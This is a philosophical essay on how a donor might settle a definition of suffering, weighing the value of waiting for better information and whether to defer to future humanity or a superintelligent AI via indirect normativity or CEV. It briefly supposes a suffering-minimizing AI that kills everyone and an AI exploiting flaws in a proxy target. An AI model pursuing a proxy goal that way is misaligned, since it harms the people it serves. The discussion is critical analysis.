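The test also helps if the donor's later self concludes that an insect's unfelt recoil matters as much as a burn. A definition of suffering that includes the recoil can keep all the clear cases, so whether the change is a correction depends on how the later self reached it. If the later self had discovered signs of feeling in insects, the donor could follow that reasoning, but then the recoil would no longer be unfelt. If the later self says that feeling was never what made burns matter, the donor should ask for an example that shows this. The donor first cared about burns patients because of how they felt, so without such an example she should conclude that her concern has been replaced.

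A definition that fails the test may still be true, but the donor would have no reason to accept it just because it came from her later self. She should judge it as she would a stranger's definition. If her concern is unsettled, more than one definition might pass, and then she has to choose between them, as Carlsmith says.

If the donor's values drift, she will probably apply the test badly, because she will think her reasons are good. She should therefore add the three conditions to her written record of clear cases now, and give the record to someone who shares her concern. The Russian did something similar with his wife, but he asked her to refuse no matter what he said. He could have asked her to listen first, and to consent only if he gave her a reason he would have accepted as a young man, such as what the moneylenders had done next door.

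## How much waiting for a better definition is worth

The donor may need years to reach a definition that passes her test, and the money she holds back helps nobody in the meantime. To decide how long to wait, she has to weigh the harm of delay against how much a better definition would improve her choice. Decision theorists have a method for calculating the value of information, which is how much better someone can expect to do by learning something before choosing. They designed the method for facts about the world, and it works for values only under further conditions.

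### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that people who maximize expected utility can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before they choose. Utility measures how good an outcome is by the chooser's own values. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces earlier versions. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note he never published, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the theorem in 1954.

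Hosiasson wrote about a photographer deciding whether to travel on Sunday to a country town where he can take pictures only if the weather is fine. Suppose going gives him a utility of 100 if it is fine and −40 if it rains, and staying home gives him 0. If fine weather and rain are equally likely, going has an expected utility of 50 − 20 = 30. With a perfect forecast, he would go only in fine weather, and his expected utility would be 50. The forecast is therefore worth 20 to him.

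The general proof has the same structure. For an act a and a possible piece of evidence e, let f(a, e) be the part of a's expected utility that comes from cases in which the person would observe e. For the photographer's trip, these parts are 50 for fine weather and −20 for rain. Then:

- Choosing now: the highest value, over all acts a, of f(a, e₁) + f(a, e₂) + …
- Looking first: the highest value of f(a, e₁), plus the highest value of f(a, e₂), and so on

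Someone who chooses now must use the same act in every term, whereas someone who looks first can use a different act in each. Looking first can't lower her total, because she could still use the same act whatever she saw. It raises the total unless a single act is best whatever she observes.

The proof assumes that the evidence is free and that getting it doesn't affect how well the acts work. A shopper who asks a dealer whether a chair is antique, for example, may prompt the dealer to raise the price. The proof also assumes that the person weighs the evidence properly and acts on it. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, adds that the result differs for people who have imprecise credences or who follow a rule other than maximizing expected utility. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified claim "clearly false". Gregory Wheeler reports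 a common reply, that learning has a hidden downside in all the apparent exceptions. A reader who looks at the last page of a detective novel, for instance, loses the suspense.

For the donor, the most important assumption is that her utilities stay the same. Suppose checking the forecast made the photographer stop caring about photographs. He would stay at home on a fine Sunday and be content, but by the values he had when he checked, he would have lost 100. MacAskill and colleagues point out that such calculations have always assumed a single evaluation of every outcome. Good's theorem therefore gives no guarantee to a donor whose values may change as she studies.

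She can partly avoid the problem by treating the definitions as hypotheses. Her fixed aim would be to reduce suffering, whatever it turns out to be, and each column of her table would show what the projects achieve if a particular definition is right. Learning the definition would then be like learning any other fact that affects her choice. This works only if there is a right definition and her later verdict is evidence of what it is.

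### Refining one's values

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar theorem for people who are unsure of their own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. At first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. Then they learn that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. They now see that "divide the orange" covers several options, one of which gives them both what they want.

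London and Mohseni call this value refinement. Formally, a person refines an act A by dividing it into two more specific acts that she had not distinguished before. After thinking about them, she gives them utilities u₁ and u₂. Let q be the probability that, if she did A without distinguishing them, she would end up doing the one with utility u₁. The theorem applies when A is among her best present options, refining costs nothing, and three conditions hold:

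1. Her present utility for A equals the average utility she expects A to have once she has refined it. In symbols, U(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂], where E means the average over everything she might conclude, weighted by probability.
2. She thinks there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.
3. She is certain that q will be above 0 and below 1, so that both specific acts remain possible.

Under these conditions, the expected value of her best option after refining is strictly greater than U(A). The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is never below a weighted average of them, and is above it whenever the numbers differ and both weights are positive. By condition 1, the expected average is U(A). But once she has distinguished the two acts, she can choose the better one instead of accepting the average.

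For example, the donor gives care for dying people a score of 100. She then realizes that this could mean either heavy sedation or pain relief that keeps patients alert. She expects to score one of them at 140 and the other at 60, but she doesn't yet know which. If her money were equally likely to fund either, its expected score would be 100. If she first works out which is better and funds that one, its expected score is 140.

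Refining the options may even let the donor avoid choosing between definitions. London and Mohseni consider a person with two values that favour different options, and show that refining an option may reveal a version that is best by both. They prove only that the chance of this is above zero if the person's beliefs don't rule it out, and it could be tiny. Still, the donor could look for such a project. If she found a way to supply morphine cheaply to hospitals that have none, it might prevent more felt unpleasantness than better hen housing does, and the patients would also be suffering by the reflective definition.

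But their theorem doesn't cover learning which definition is correct. The donor can choose between funding sedation and funding the alternative, but if she funds hens, she can't also choose whether felt unpleasantness is the right definition. To work out what learning the correct definition is worth, she needs Good's theorem, with the definitions as hypotheses.

### When the later verdict might be drift

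London and Mohseni set transformative experiences aside, saying that they are modelling how people specify commitments they already have. This excludes value drift by stipulation, but their formal conditions exclude only some kinds of drift. Condition 1 excludes the pill that would remove the donor's concern for others, because she now gives care for dying people a score of 100 and expects to give it 0 after taking the pill.

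A different drug could satisfy all the conditions. Suppose it picked one of the two kinds of care at random and made the donor score it at 140 and the other at 60. Her expected score for each would still be 100, and the two scores would certainly differ. According to the theorem, she should expect to gain 40 by taking the drug, but that gain is measured only by the scores she would give after taking it. The drug would teach her nothing about either kind of care, so by her present values she would gain nothing.

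So the theorem gives the donor a reason to reflect only if her later scores are better-informed versions of her present ones. She can't establish this from the equation in condition 1, so she has to look at how she would reach the later scores, as her own test requires. She also has to leave out of the calculation any gain that depends on a change she would reject.

### The price of the right definition

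The donor's invented table can show what learning the right definition would be worth. Without learning anything, she gets the highest expected score by protecting insects, at 2,025. If she could learn the right definition before spending, she would fund hens if it was felt unpleasantness, dying people if it was the reflective definition, and insects if it was aversive processing:

0.5 × 300 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,180

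Knowing the definition would add 155 points. If waiting reduced what every project achieved by the same proportion, it would raise her expected score only when that reduction was less than 155 ÷ 2,180, or about 7%. The limit is low because most of her expected score comes from the 10,000 points for insects, which she would get without waiting.

Suppose she decides that an unfelt recoil doesn't matter and drops the aversive-processing definition. Her remaining credences, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.625 for felt unpleasantness and 0.375 for the reflective definition. Without learning more, she would now choose hens, with an expected value of 0.625 × 300 = 187.5. If she could learn which definition was right, she could expect 0.625 × 300 + 0.375 × 100 = 225. She could lose up to 37.5 ÷ 225, or about 17%, of that by waiting and still do as well as if she acted now. Her expected total is much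 smaller than before, but learning the answer is more likely to change what she does.

Real inquiry can be wrong, so suppose her study of the two definitions has a 90% chance of identifying the right one, whichever it is. It will point to felt unpleasantness with a probability of 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6. She funds hens if it does, which contributes 0.625 × 0.9 × 300 = 168.75 to her expected score, and dying people if it doesn't, which contributes 0.4 × 100 = 40. The total is 208.75, and the limit falls to about 10%. The table gives the limit for other levels of reliability. The limits for three definitions are calculated as if mistakes were split equally between the two wrong ones.

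| How often the inquiry is right | Largest loss she can afford, two definitions | Largest loss she can afford, three definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 17% | 7% |
| 90% of the time | 10% | 0.8% |
| 80% of the time | 3% | None |
| 75% of the time | None | None |

Under two definitions, an inquiry that is right less than about 77% of the time is worthless to her, because she should fund hens whatever the result.

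Overconfidence can make waiting harmful even if the delay itself does no harm. Suppose a 90% reliable inquiry into all three definitions favours the reflective one. Aversive processing still has about a 3% chance of being right, and insects would score 10,000 if it were, so they still have the highest expected score. A donor who treated the inquiry's result as certain would fund dying people instead. Her expected score from inquiring would be about 1,970, compared with 2,025 without inquiring. A donor who distrusts the 10,000 may not mind the lower score, but then she should remove the 10,000 from the table before deciding whether to wait.

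She should also allow for the chance that she will stop caring while she waits. A one-in-six chance that she ends up spending the money on herself would cancel the expected gain from learning which of the two definitions is right. She can reduce this risk by putting the money in a charitable trust.

### Moral information

MacAskill and colleagues apply the same method to "moral information", their term for arguments, experiences and anything else that should, as a matter of evidence, change someone's confidence in a fundamental moral claim.

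In one of their examples, the leader of a foundation can spend $10 million on malaria nets or on campaigns to move hens out of cages. Every $100 provides one healthy year of human life through nets, or moves 3,800 hens. She is 99% sure that moving hens has no value, and gives 1% credence to the view that moving one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The nets would provide 100,000 healthy years. The hen campaigns would be worth 3.8 million healthy years if the view that values them is right, but only 38,000 in expectation, so she should choose the nets.

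If she could learn for certain which view was right, she would have a 1% chance of gaining 3.7 million healthy years by switching. That is worth 37,000 healthy years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide with nets. If her total budget were fixed, she should be willing to spend about 27% of it on finding out. If she could only consult the philosophical literature, and thought it was right 90% of the time, consulting it would be worth about $2.3 million. At 75% it would be worth about $300,000, and at 70% nothing, because she would buy the nets whatever she read.

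The credences are invented, but the example shows that research on moral questions can be worth a large share of a budget even if the answer probably won't change the decision. It also shows that the value of this research depends heavily on how reliable philosophical inquiry is, which is very hard to measure. MacAskill and colleagues observe that foundations spend almost nothing on such questions. They suggest that people could estimate how likely they are to change their minds by looking back at how long they have studied a question, how often they changed their view and how much difference the changes made.

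Such a record can mislead. MacAskill and colleagues report an objection from Christian Tarsney that frequent changes of mind may be signs of overconfidence rather than learning. They reply that overconfidence can also stop people from changing their minds when they should, as can self-interest and the wish to conform. Both points are fair, so the donor should count only the changes of view that pass her test.

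### What delay costs

A patient who is dying this winter gains nothing from a gift next year. Next year's gift would help other patients, though, so waiting increases the total amount of suffering only if the money does less good later. It might not, because the donor could earn interest or charities might find cheaper ways to help.

Delay does cause a permanent loss when a project would have ended some suffering sooner. Suppose the donor's money could win an immediate ban on cages that would otherwise come in thirty years. Every year she waits, another year's hens live in cages, and after five years she has lost a sixth of the benefit. If her other projects lost value at the same rate, a five-year inquiry that was certain to find the right one of the two definitions would only break even. An inquiry into all three definitions would break even at about two years.

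Some opportunities close all at once rather than gradually, as when a parliament votes on a bill or a research team breaks up because its grant runs out. MacAskill and colleagues describe a student choosing between law and charity work, for whom perfect moral information would be worth about sixteen years of a forty-year career. But they warn that a person who studies ethics for too long may lose career options. The years lost may also be the most valuable if people have most of their influence late in their careers.

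The remaining danger is that the inquiry never ends, because there is always another book to read. London and Mohseni offer a rule for stopping. If every round of refinement loses the same amount of value, a person should continue as long as she expects the next round to gain at least that much. They prove that this is the best policy if the expected gains shrink steadily towards zero. The donor's expected gains may not shrink that way, since she could read for a year without changing her mind and then find one argument that changes her whole view of insects.

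No inquiry can be worth more than learning the right definition for certain, so the limits of 7% and 17% apply to all her inquiries into the definition combined. She would have to recalculate the limits if she found a new project or changed her scores, but she can't reset them just because she is still uncertain.

### Vinding on research priorities

In *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*, Vinding (2022) argues that people who want to improve the world generally do too little research, in which he includes reading other people's work. He accepts much of the case for acting now. People learn practical lessons by acting and get clearer feedback, and nobody needs more research to know that factory farming is bad. But we can know that a problem is serious without knowing whether it is the most serious one or which remedy works best. He thinks an action that seems good can turn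 out to be harmful because of a single overlooked consideration.

He also suspects that people are biased towards acting too early, because visible action shows others that they care and questioning their friends' values is uncomfortable. He recommends spending at least a year on fundamental values, another on which problems are most important, and another on how to address them. The year on values is less than 3% of a forty-year career.

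The donor's figures partly support this advice. If the year reduces what she could achieve by 2.5%, it is worthwhile with the two definitions as long as her inquiry is right at least about 80% of the time. With all three, it would have to be right at least about 93% of the time, which few people could expect of a year's reading. But the year would probably also improve her choice of projects, which the calculation leaves out.

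One might expect Vinding to favour research on consciousness, since the donor needs to know whether insects feel anything. Vinding (2022), in *Why I don’t prioritize consciousness research*, says that it has real benefits but is not among the best uses of additional resources. Vinding gives four reasons:

- Scientists tend to reach the same discoveries eventually, whoever pays for the work. Someone else would very probably have formulated general relativity without Einstein, whereas the Russian Revolution could easily have turned out differently. He concludes that people can make more difference by influencing values and politics.
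- Many academic centres already study consciousness, but none focuses primarily on reducing suffering impartially.
- The main obstacle is that people are unwilling to act. Most Americans already say that many insects are sentient, and that farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do.
- Cruel people could use a better understanding of consciousness to cause more suffering.

Some promising approaches to consciousness may be neglected even if the field as a whole is not. Vinding answers that scientists will probably find those approaches eventually too. A commenter thought that research on consciousness, especially in other animals, was still very neglected relative to its importance, and doubted that changing people's values was any easier.

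The donor would pay to protect insects if she knew that they suffered, so unwillingness isn't holding her back. Vinding's point about convergence applies to her better. If other people will pay for the experiments anyway, she can wait for the results and spend her money elsewhere. But the results could take a long time. If her grant would bring an answer ten years sooner, and other donors would act on it too, the grant might do more good than her table suggests.

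Laboratory research won't show, however, whether an unfelt recoil matters to her. So a person can consistently follow both of Vinding's recommendations. She can leave most of the research on insect nerves to scientists, but she has to think about her own values herself, or at least check the reasoning of whoever does that thinking for her.

### When to act and when to keep looking

The donor has no reason to wait if the answer wouldn't change her gift. If she were choosing between two burns units, all the definitions would count the same patients, and she should fund the unit that treats them better. She should also act if a good opportunity is about to close and the loss would exceed her limit.

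A donor should look for a better definition of suffering before giving if different definitions would send her money to different places, she has a realistic chance of finding the right one, and little would be lost by waiting. The choice between helping hens and helping dying people could meet these conditions. She should set a time limit in advance, based on the most she could gain from the inquiry.

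The donor has reasons to give part of the money now and keep the rest, although the arithmetic alone doesn't favour this, just as it didn't favour splitting a gift between projects. Money she gives now is safe from any later change in her values, and she can learn from how the charity spends it. Vinding suggests devoting a substantial share of one's resources, perhaps a quarter, to direct action, partly because it keeps people motivated. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, he warns that work on suffering in the far future can become a game of abstractions, and says that helping nearby insects is one way to prevent this. The donor could guard against it by paying for some patients' care now while she studies the harder cases.

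If her concern for suffering is unsettled, there may be no right definition to discover. In that case, waiting for one gains nothing, and the hens would spend the intervening years in cages. If she thinks a right definition is as likely to exist as not, the expected gain from a perfect inquiry into the two definitions is halved, and waiting is worthwhile only if it loses no more than about 9%.

She should therefore first briefly check whether informed people who share her concern can agree. If they can't, she should choose a definition and spend the money. She can still look for projects that do well on all the definitions she hasn't ruled out, and she should keep following the research on whether insects feel anything.

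## Leaving the definition to humanity's future or to a machine

The donor may never reach a definition that passes her test. She has one lifetime to study the question and will read only a small part of what people write about it. She could instead leave the question to people who live long after her, or to a machine that reasons better than anyone alive, and arrange for her money to follow their conclusions.

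These judges could be more reliable than her later self. Thousands of researchers can catch mistakes that one reader would miss, and they are unlikely to all be biased by jobs with egg producers. But she trusted her later self partly because it would still share her concern for suffering. Unless there is an independent fact about what suffering is, other people's conclusions may reflect only their own values. She also can't check whether people not yet born would give up anything to prevent the clear cases.

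Mistakes could also do more damage. If a government or a very powerful AI adopts a poor definition, there may be nobody left who can correct it, whereas a donor whose later self adopts one misspends only her own money.

### Specifying a method instead of values

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what values people should give an AI far more intelligent than they are. If the AI gained a decisive advantage over everyone else, those values would shape humanity's future, but its designers may not know what they truly want or what is good for them. Bostrom proposed indirect normativity, in which the designers specify a process for finding values and the AI carries it out. For example, they could refer the AI to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions (Pablo, *Indirect normativity*).

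Bostrom points out that even designers who were certain that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad would face hard questions. They would have to decide which brain states count as pleasure or pain, whether two identical copies of a brain state contain twice as much pleasure as one, and whether there can be pleasures that nobody is conscious of. The last question is close to the donor's question about the insect's recoil. If the designers built a wrong answer into the AI, it might act on that answer forever.

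People use indirect methods in ordinary life. A woman may appoint her sister to make medical decisions for her because she can't list the right treatment for every illness she might get. This works well if the sister knows her and wants what she would want. An AI's designers would have to specify both conditions, and a mistake in the method could be as harmful as a mistake in the definition.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

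The best-known method of this kind comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which predates Bostrom's book. The paper starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who hands Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B.

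Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out and act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The AI would act only where these wishes agree, and would ignore any desire that people wouldn't want it to consider.

The condition that we be more like the people we wish we were requires more than better information. In another example, Fred plans to murder Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his. If he did, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. The donor could discount her disgust at beetles in the same way if she wished she were free of it.

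Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far an AI should trust an extrapolation:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the person's later wishes are. If the donor might reach any of several definitions, depending on small accidents, her volition has a large spread.
- **Muddle** is how far the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the later wish to the present person. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need a long education, and at a long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible.

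The donor's test similarly requires her to be able to follow the reasons for a new definition. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could still give distant wishes some weight, but more as warnings than as instructions. Suppose our distant descendants would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good one to stop anyone from destroying all of it. The donor could treat a definition whose reasons she can't follow as grounds for avoiding irreversible harm to insects, without spending all her money on them. Yudkowsky soon had doubts about building such rules into the starting procedure, because they might make it too hard to change later.

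Agreement depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are, not just on how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. If the wishes don't agree at all, Yudkowsky thinks the AI should stop safely instead of forcing an answer. So an AI running CEV might find that humanity has no shared wish about the meditator's ache.

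Yudkowsky also saw that the method could be circular. He points out that nobody can ask what definition of the made-up word "flongy" they would choose if they were flongier. But people can ask what definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more, and then what that wiser self would choose. Similarly, the donor can make progress by asking what she would call suffering if she knew how a hen's brain works, but not by asking what she would call suffering if she understood it perfectly. Like the small steps that a reader suggested to Carlsmith, this helps only while she can tell what counts as an improvement. Yudkowsky accepts that programmers would have to choose a starting procedure, and that different reasonable choices might lead to different results.

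He intended CEV to guide what an AI does, and denied that CEV has moral authority over what people believe. If CEV did something he disagreed with, he wouldn't be obliged to change his opinion. He even thought an AI might harm people by arguing with them or displaying its reasoning. If people could answer moral questions only by consulting their extrapolated selves, those selves would have no method of their own for finding an answer.

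The donor might accept that an AI should act on humanity's definition of suffering, as she accepts the result of an election, and still believe the definition is wrong.

### What humanity might permit

Yudkowsky considered a case where only 20% of people would care about fairness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might then agree that anyone can do whatever they like with their own computers, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The rule wouldn't hurt the people who voted for it. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

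Yudkowsky still refused to write in a ban. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers building a powerful AI and asked what advice he could give them that they might accept. They wouldn't give up their religion, but they might agree to extrapolate everyone's wishes if they feared that their own moral rules contained mistakes. He thought he should follow the same advice, because he expected any rights he wrote in himself to include several errors.

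Yudkowsky suggested a Last Judge as a possible safeguard. This person would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge would be right to veto a future with widespread torture, but could also veto a real moral improvement. Someone from 1800 who saw the year 2000, for example, might have rejected it because of interracial marriage. Yudkowsky was certain that even a very good future would contain something that would horrify people today.

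People often asked Tomasik why he didn't trust CEV to deal with problems such as the suffering of wild animals. He answered in *CEV* that he would welcome a reasonable extrapolation of his own values, but that humanity's values are not his. Some people want to spread life through the universe however much suffering it contains, some want to protect wild nature from interference, and some want to create new universes in laboratories because the idea excites them. He hoped that some of them would change their minds if they understood what they were asking for, but expected that others would not. He thought CEV might even be worse than an AI that filled the universe with paperclips, if the paperclips left less room for suffering.

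One reader replied that victims usually care far more about not being tortured than anyone else cares about torturing them, so the victims' wishes should prevail. The reader also thought that people care more about animals than their shopping suggests, since those who buy meat from cruel farms also support laws against cruelty.

The first reply works for human victims, because their wishes count in CEV, but it doesn't work directly for hens or insects. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI starts from the wishes of living humans, who can later decide whether to include chimpanzees. A hen's aversion to its cage therefore matters only as much as people want it to. Yudkowsky suggested that future people might see keeping chimpanzees in cages as a crime, but the method doesn't guarantee that they would.

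Tomasik objects that the choice of whom to include is arbitrary. Designers could include animals, dead people or people who might have been born, and any boundary they drew would reflect their own values. Another reader answered that the result is not completely arbitrary, since extrapolating human wishes rules out many possible values. But the boundary is an especially serious problem for suffering, because designers who wanted to include every creature that can suffer would need to know which creatures those are, which is part of what they hoped to learn from the AI.

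Excluding people with repugnant values would create other problems. The same reader warned that if each group built an AI for its own values, each would have a reason to launch first and might skip safety checks. Tomasik had doubted that his own cooperation would lead anyone else to cooperate. He also thought that armies and companies would never adopt CEV, and that it would be more useful to spread concern for wild animals among the people who might one day control an AI.

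He later added a note saying that in 2013–2014 he had become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV. He still thought nobody was likely to implement it in a pure form and was apprehensive about what it would conclude. But he had changed his view of compromise, in which people give up some of what they want so that they don't end up with nothing. Compromise could be a good reason for the donor to support a shared procedure, but it isn't evidence that the procedure would identify suffering correctly.

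### Whether reflective people would agree

Compromise would matter less if people agreed after enough reflection. Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect more agreement than we see today. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, and some rest on impulses that people would like to be rid of. He also observes that the wishes of two groups who hate each other cancel out because they are opposed, while the wishes of people who love everyone, as he says of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, are compatible and add up.

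This is a plausible reason to expect agreement about burns patients. It is weaker for the contested cases, because two equally compassionate people can disagree about whether an ache that nobody minds calls for compassion. Tomasik similarly notes that non-religious people who have thought about abortion for a long time still disagree about whether it is wrong.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), one of the *Better Futures* essays from the research group Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill also doubt that most people would come to the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. People might learn a moral truth and not care about it, and if there is no moral truth, their values might remain far apart however long they reflected. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about a future in which some people aim at what is best and bargain with the rest, although they warn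 that threats could spoil such bargains.

Bargaining could help the donor's cause even if most people never share her concern. Someone who wants to run detailed simulations of evolution may not care whether the simulated animals feel pain, and might agree to leave the pain out in return for something small. But the animals can't bargain for themselves, so the donor, or someone like her, must have something to offer. She must also know which features of the simulation to object to, so she still needs a definition for the hard cases.

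### Bob's suffering-reducing AI

Some defenders of CEV regard Yudkowsky's version as only a first attempt to describe the right target. In an online discussion with Vladimir Nesov, Thomas Cederborg argued that this view makes it too easy to dismiss criticism. He imagines Bob, who is sure that an AI should aim to reduce suffering. Whenever someone finds a fault in one of Bob's designs, Bob blames his imperfect definition of suffering and tries to improve it.

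A better definition wouldn't fix Bob's project, because the fault lies in its aim. Dead creatures don't suffer, so an AI whose only aim is to eliminate suffering could do so by killing everyone. This is true on all five candidate definitions. If Bob blames every failure on one version of the project, he can never discover that he should abandon the project altogether.

Cederborg thinks CEV has a fault of the same kind. He gives three reasons why an AI that does what a group wants could be terrible for the individuals in it:

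1. Many people seem to want to hurt others.
2. An individual is extremely vulnerable to a powerful AI that is trying to hurt her.
3. In a large group, no individual has much say over whether the AI adopts wishes about her.

Cederborg compares the group to a man named Steve and the individuals to Steve's cells. An AI could do what Steve would want on reflection and destroy all his cells, perhaps because Steve would rather exist in some other form. He concludes that each person should have meaningful influence over the wishes that concern her. He thinks an AI that gave people such influence would no longer be doing what a group wants, and so would not be running CEV.

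Nesov replied that any target people can state today is only a stand-in for the right one. An AI that pursued a stand-in too strongly would exploit its flaws, as a school judged only by exam results may stop teaching anything else. So the AI should keep improving its account of the target, stay open to correction, and never pursue the target more strongly than the current account justifies. Nesov saw little use in debating the details of particular versions. He also suggested that people could have more influence within their own boundaries, as they do in their own homes, so that the group's wishes wouldn't override everything.

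Part of the disagreement is about what "CEV" means. Nesov uses "something like CEV" for any provisional answer to the question CEV is meant to answer, and holds that a proposal that isn't worth aiming at isn't a properly constructed CEV. Nobody can show that a target defined this way is bad, but the definition doesn't help anyone choose a target either.

Critics can object to such a target once someone gives it content. "What humanity would want" is a substantive proposal, and Cederborg can reasonably object that it leaves individuals unprotected. Critics can also ask whether there is a right answer at all, and how anyone would recognize that a new version was better than the old one. Nesov is right that a flaw in one version doesn't refute the others. A flaw counts against the whole approach only if it comes from something every version shares.

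Yudkowsky considered starting from each individual's wishes instead of the group's. He rejected this because a collective procedure could later hand control to individuals, whereas an individual one could never become collective. This argument is strong if the collective procedure works as he hoped, but if Cederborg's fears are correct, the group might do terrible things before it handed over control.

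The donor can also learn from Bob. She says she cares about whatever really matters in suffering, which she could use to explain away any objection to her goal. Her clear cases limit this, since she would have to reject any definition that excluded the burns patient. But even a perfect definition wouldn't explain why she should rehouse hens instead of killing them painlessly. To explain that, she has to say she also cares about the hens' lives, or that there are things she won't do to reduce suffering.

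### The long reflection

Humanity could also postpone the decision without giving it to a machine. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a "long reflection". People would first reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters. They would then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future would be best, and avoid irreversible choices until they had done so.

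The idea supports protecting humanity's survival, even for someone who fears that the future will contain terrible suffering. Survival has option value, which is the value of being able to choose later with better information, because people who survive can find out what suffering is and change their plans. If humanity dies out, nobody will be able to make that choice, and wild animals will go on suffering with no one to help them.

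The argument assumes that the people in power later will reflect and care about the answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that humanity survives and spreads through space, and that this is worth either 100 or −100, depending on how much suffering it causes. Careful rulers would notice if it was going to be bad and stop, for a result of 0, while careless rulers would carry on regardless. Suppose also that each kind of ruler is equally likely to be in charge.

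If spreading through space has a 40% chance of being bad under either kind of ruler, the option to stop is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20. But careful rulers are less likely to make harmful plans. Suppose the chance is 10% under careful rulers and 70% under careless ones, which is still 40% on average. The option is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5. It does nothing to reduce the expected harm under careless rulers, which is 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35.

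Option value is therefore smallest in the futures that someone concerned with suffering should fear most. Survival may still be good, since careful rulers might create a very good future and careless ones might do less harm than the example assumes. But the donor has reason to care about who will be in power and what they will value, as well as whether anyone survives. A long reflection also does nothing for animals that suffer during it. If people spent two centuries deciding whether hens matter, more than a hundred generations of hens could live in cages in the meantime.

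### Ants and people

All these proposals assume that a better judge could answer our question. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer doubts that this would hold for an AI as far above us as we are above ants. He imagines that ants had made humans serve the ants' interests, and describes the results in short memoirs by those humans.

In the first, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters. They never study disease, because ants have no concept of it, so they can't help when the colonies start to die. Other humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the colonies. In a more cautious version, the humans are allowed to act only in ways that ants can recognize. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use a drug against the fungus, and many colonies collapse.

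The last memoir is the closest to CEV. In it, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel close to the speed of light, to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer isn't sure that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand space travel would be very different from a real ant. The council might simply give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but that would be a human conclusion about what is good for ants.

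A far more capable AI could put the donor's concept of suffering in the same position. It might be able to create minds with states that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant in any sense we know, and that fit none of the five candidate definitions. Her examples of burns, panic and grief might not settle whether she would want to prevent such states. In that case, the AI could still choose an answer for her, but it wouldn't be discovering one that her concern already implied.

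If AI never gets too far ahead of us, Conitzer thinks people might, with a lot of help, be able to follow its reasons and contribute to its decisions. He is not confident of this, partly because physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. He also thinks people could be more comfortable leaving decisions to AI if moral realism were true, since AI would be more likely than we are to find the moral truth. But he asks whether we would accept that truth if it required humanity to die out gradually and make way for a society of lizards.

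Conitzer also raises the possibility that an AI might know far more than we do about the physical world and still have no experiences of its own, like a scientist who knows everything about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. If suffering is felt unpleasantness, such an AI would never have felt it and would have to rely on what people told it. But the AI would have no such disadvantage if suffering is any aversive processing, and it might then be a better judge than any human. The donor therefore needs some view about which definition is right before deciding how far to trust the machine's.
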